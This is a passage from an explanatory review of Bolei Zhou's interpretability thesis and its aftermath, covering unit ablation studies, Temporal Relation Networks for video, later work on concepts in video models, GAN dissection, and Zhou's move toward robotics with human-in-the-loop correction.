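Online workers generally found these explanations more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM or the thesis's ranking of single units. This is evidence that people like the explanations, but an explanation can seem reasonable and still be incomplete. For a 50-layer ResNet, the residual averaged 65.9%, so the named concepts didn't cover most of what the network used. Zhou and colleagues note that a larger vocabulary might not solve this, because some features may not correspond to any human concept.

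Later methods deal with the limited vocabulary in different ways. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) looks for meaningful directions without labelled concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) accounts for the whole score apart from a constant, but does so by treating everything outside the discovered concepts as one more component.

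### What happens when a unit is switched off

Dividing a score among units is arithmetic on the network's last layer. Ablation, or switching off a unit to see what the network loses, tests more directly whether the unit matters.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one category are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

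(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average response to the category it responds to most and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. A unit that responds to only one category scores 1.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a CNN trained on ten categories of small pictures, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

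This challenges Zhou's approach, but Network Dissection measures how well a unit matches a concept, not how selective it is for a class. A unit that responds to beds will respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it can match the concept "bed" well and have only moderate class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features, and that their results may not extend to it.

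Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in June 2018, a month after Zhou submitted the thesis. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 categories, so a loss of 23 points in one category lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

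For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Some of this could be luck, since with 365 categories and 200 test pictures in each, the worst-hit category will usually show some loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, as in the rotation test, and found that this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit category less than removing single units did.

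They also tested whether a unit's match with labelled concepts predicts what the unit does. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's IoU scores with those concepts, which scene category would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. On two other copies, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time. Because there were hundreds of categories to choose from, this is good evidence that the labels are related to what the units do.

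Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, suggest another reason why removing a selective unit may do little harm: other units in the layer can stand in for it. They found signs of this in the early layers of networks trained on small images, but not in a network trained on ImageNet.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the ablation experiments to groups of units. Their classifier was a VGG network trained on 365 types of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each type, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on the training pictures fell when they removed each one. They then measured the effect of removing groups of units on different pictures.

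The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%. Without those four units it scored 64.0%, and without the top 20 it scored 53.5%. Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, although it could no longer recognise most other scenes.

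Other categories showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing all the others reduced it by only 3.6 points. Each category therefore depends mostly on a small group of units. Bau and colleagues chose these groups by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, not by their labels, so the experiment doesn't show that every unit in them has a label that describes it well. But the units that were important to the most categories tended to match labelled concepts best.

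## What research did the thesis call for, and what came of it?

The last research chapter of the thesis moves from photographs to video. In a single frame, opening a book looks much like closing it or pretending to open it, but the order of events distinguishes them. Zhou built the Temporal Relation Network (TRN) to use that order. He ended the thesis with a two-page plan for future research.

### Comparing frames in order

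A TRN starts with an ordinary CNN, which turns each selected frame i into a list of numbers f_i, the pooled responses of its last layer before the output. It then compares frames in pairs:

T₂(V) = h( Σ_(i<j) g(f_i, f_j) ).

V is the video, and g is a small network that receives two frames, always with the earlier one first. One more layer, h, turns the sum into a score for each activity. Because the frames are in order, g can distinguish opening a book from closing one. Similar networks do this for sets of three to eight frames, and the final score is T₂ + T₃ + … + T₈.

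Eight frames can be grouped into 247 different sets of two or more. In training, Zhou used three random sets of each size below eight, plus the full set, for a total of 19. The CNN processes each frame only once, so a TRN can keep up with live video from a webcam.

The main test was Something-Something, a collection of 108,499 short videos in which people handle objects. Its 174 categories include pairs of similar actions, such as "tearing something into two pieces" and "tearing something just a little bit".

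| Model | Correct first guesses (validation videos) |
|---|---|
| One frame | 11.4% |
| Seven frames, averaged without regard to order | 18.5% |
| Seven frames in order | 31.0% |
| Multi-scale TRN (sets of two to eight frames) | 34.4% |
| Multi-scale TRN with optical flow added | 42.0% |

Optical flow is an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The 34.4% seems to include a small gain from averaging over ten crops of each frame, since Zhou reports 33.0% for the multi-scale TRN in another experiment. Most of the improvement over averaging the frames comes from using their order, because both seven-frame models receive the same amount of video.

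Zhou also trained TRNs on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell clearly on Something-Something, most of all for one-way movements such as "moving something down", but didn't change on UCF101, a collection of YouTube clips. A network can therefore do well on UCF101 without learning anything about the order of events.

Zhou calls the TRN more interpretable than earlier video networks, meaning that one can see which frames led to the answer. He ranks sets of frames by how strongly the network responds to them. In one video, a person pretends to open something. Given the best single frame, the network's top guess was "unfolding something", with a probability of 4.5%, and a pair of frames raised this to 16.4%. With three frames, its top guess was the correct category, at 82.8%. If h is linear, as output layers usually are, each set of frames adds an identifiable amount to the score, much as each position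 does in a CAM.

Knowing which frames matter does not reveal what the network detects in them. Zhou did not run Network Dissection on the TRN or count its concept detectors, and he reports no test in which he removed the top-ranked frames to see whether the answer changed. A closer look would have helped explain how the TRN recognises "moving something down" when the CNN averages its responses over all positions, leaving no explicit record in f_i of where an object is. Kowal (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, reviews evidence that the pattern of responses across a CNN's units retains some information about position. The TRN may rely on this information, but the chapter does not establish whether it does.

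### Concepts inside video models

Zhou wanted to go from naming one activity to understanding a whole scene. Cooking, for example, includes washing bowls, cutting vegetables and boiling water, and he wanted a system to identify each action and how the actions are connected. He had begun by helping to build the Moments dataset, a million videos labelled with over 300 basic actions such as "opening" and "bouncing". He also planned to interpret video networks to find out what they had learned and why they failed.

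Zhou later published new video recognition methods, and other groups studied what concepts these networks contain, which has proved difficult. As of August 2025, Kowal knew of no counterpart to Network Dissection for video that covered more than two concepts. Outlining everything in every frame to build one would take enormous effort, and nobody has a full list of what to outline. Besides objects and colours, the list would have to include flickering, directed motion and combinations such as an object moving left.

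Kowal and his co-authors therefore measured just two broad kinds of information: static, which a single frame can supply, and dynamic, which takes several. They gave networks pairs of videos with the same motion but different visual styles, and pairs with the same appearance but shuffled frames. For each pair, they measured how much information each unit's responses to the two videos shared. All the networks were heavily biased towards static information, except for some that process motion in a separate stream and feed it into the stream for appearance. Something-Something was a better test of dynamic information than Diving48, a set of diving videos that researchers had built for that purpose. This result agrees with Zhou's shuffling experiment. The study also provides the unit-level measurement that his chapter lacks, although only for these two kinds of information.

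A network that uses motion need not have any single feature for it. Suppose a ball rolls to the left. One feature could respond to leftward motion, or one could respond to "ball on the right" and another, a moment later, to "ball in the middle". Both arrangements give the network the information it needs. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, devised a way to tell them apart. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, each 16 frames long. For each video, they computed

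C = (1/T) Σ_t (a_t − ā)(τ_t − τ̄),

where T is the number of frames, a_t is a feature's response at the ball's position in frame t, τ_t is a property of the motion such as speed, and ā and τ̄ are averages over the video.

Li and colleagues spread the ball's starting positions so widely, including off the screen, that the ball is equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same average response in every frame, so its C averages to zero over many videos. If the average is clearly different from zero, the feature must depend on more than the ball's current position.

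All three video models tested had such features. DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately, had none, as expected. But the test can't identify which aspect of motion a feature represents, and a feature that merely tracked the frame number could also pass. When Li and colleagues erased the temporal features that sparse autoencoders had found, the effect on recognising Something-Something videos was mixed compared with erasing static features. So there is now good evidence that video models contain features for motion, but much less evidence about how the models use them.

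Sparse autoencoders also have trouble following a concept through time. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they find features for objects, scene elements and actions, but that these features flicker. The correlation between a feature's value at one moment and the next was 36% lower than in the original representation. If a feature switches on and off while a cup stays in view, it is hard to use that feature to describe what happens to the cup.

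### Cause and effect, from videos to simulated streets

Zhou's second aim was for robots to plan. A robot that understands what an action causes can combine actions to reach a goal. He saw the TRN as a first step because it infers how an object changed between two moments. He also tested whether it could predict an activity from the start of a video.

After seeing the first half of each video in Jester, a collection of hand gestures, the TRN named 78.4% of the gestures correctly, compared with 41.4% for a model that used single frames. On Something-Something, the figures were 19.1% and 10.1%. With only the first quarter of the frames, the TRN's lead on Something-Something shrank to two percentage points. In MIT News' *Helping computers fill in the gaps between video frames*, Zhou called early prediction important for robots and said he hoped to teach the TRN some of the physics of everyday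 objects. But a network can learn to predict how a video continues from regularities in the videos alone, which is different from knowing what would happen if the robot did something else.

Zhou's later research deals with this gap through simulation. He taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2018 to 2021 and then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles. His group published MetaDrive, a driving simulator for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. More recent projects in his lab's *Publications* list simulate city pavements for small vehicles and delivery robots.

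*Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025) explains why Zhou uses both video and simulation. He wrote the post as chief AI scientist of Coco Robotics, which operates delivery robots. Coco plans to train a navigation model on the video its robots record, but Zhou notes that this does not directly teach causal understanding or how to act in unfamiliar situations. The company therefore trains the model further in simulated streets, some of which it reconstructs from the same videos. In 2018 Zhou had hoped to discover cause and effect in videos. Under the 2025 plan, the robot gets general knowledge of what streets look like from video and learns the consequences of its actions by trying them in simulation. The post describes the company's strategy but gives no results.

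### From measuring interpretability to using it

After using Network Dissection to measure interpretability, Zhou wrote that his next step was to improve it. Some of the clearest progress came from work on networks that make images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into pictures and another learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. In *GAN Dissection* (2019), a team led by Bau and including Zhou looked for units in the first network that match objects. Generated pictures come without human labels, so the team used a separate network to label their pixels. They then switched units on and off to see how the picture changed.

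In later experiments on such generators, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found these effects strong enough to use in a demonstration painting program. A user marks part of a scene, and the program activates or silences the relevant units to add, remove or change objects there. This is more direct evidence than an overlap score, because anyone can see what the units do. But it comes from networks that generate pictures, and doesn't show that a unit with the same label in a recognition network has the same influence.

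Zhou's own group concentrated on controlling what image generators produce. CUHK (2019) described methods from his team that could change a person's apparent age in a photograph or improve the lighting in a selfie. Several later papers look for meaningful directions in a GAN's latent space, the space of numbers from which it makes a picture. Moving along one direction might make a face look older while changing little else. This gave the group a practical use for interpretation that did not require each concept to have its own unit.

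Other researchers have tried to build interpretability into a model from the start. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts and then bases its answer on those scores, which a person can check. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) extends the idea to video with MoTIF, a model that shows which concepts support a prediction and when. On demanding datasets, MoTIF is more accurate when concepts can influence one another, but its explanations are clearest when it tracks each concept separately. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) describes concept-based video recognition as still at an early stage and compares lists of concepts, from detailed descriptions to simple objects and actions, to find which kind suits video best. Zhou contributed to related work on images, *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization* (2025).

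The boldest part of the plan was to extract knowledge from expert models. Programs had beaten the best human players at Go and matched dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer. Zhou asked what players and doctors could learn from them, and he wanted to build interfaces to help people do so. His closest work to this goal was two papers on breast X-rays, written with Jimmy Wu and others. In one, from 2018, experts identified the visual patterns that a CNN uses to classify mammograms. The other, *DeepMiner* (2021), was about finding interpretable representations for the same task.

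The best-known attempt to teach people what a model has learned came from outside Zhou's group. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters. This is very close to what Zhou proposed for Go. In a board game with fixed rules, a strong program can check whether a move is good, but a doctor who learns a new visual sign from a model has no such quick check.

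### What Zhou has said since

The emphasis of Zhou's public statements changed gradually. In 2019, when *MIT Technology Review* named him one of its innovators under 35 in the Asia-Pacific region, he told CUHK that his group would keep developing "interpretable, robust, and safe AI technologies". He organised or co-organised tutorials on interpretable machine learning for computer vision each year from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 he instead organised a tutorial on "human-centered AI", and he taught a course on the same theme at UCLA. His CV from about that time lists interpretability among the properties that interest him, along with steerability, fairness and bias.

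Zhou's UCLA profile still describes his focus as "interpretable and trustworthy human-AI interaction". But of the 34 papers from 2025 and 2026 on his lab's list, only one has "interpretable" in its title, and most are about driving, robots or city streets. Titles are a rough guide, since a paper can use interpretability without naming it there.

His recent writing is more specific about safety and human oversight. The US National Science Foundation is funding him from 2024 to 2027 to study assistive driving and exoskeletons that learn under a person's supervision. The project's abstract, CPS-VO's *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a person who watches the machine as it learns, steps in when it does something unsafe and demonstrates the correct action. The machine learns from these corrections without a separate reward signal, and the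 abstract lists safety and AI alignment among the expected benefits. At Coco, remote operators also help robots in uncertain situations, and Zhou wants the robots to learn from every intervention.

In both cases people judge the machine by its behaviour. Neither the abstract nor the Coco post mentions looking at a model's internal units or features, so it's unclear from them whether Zhou thinks the methods in his thesis should be used for this kind of oversight.
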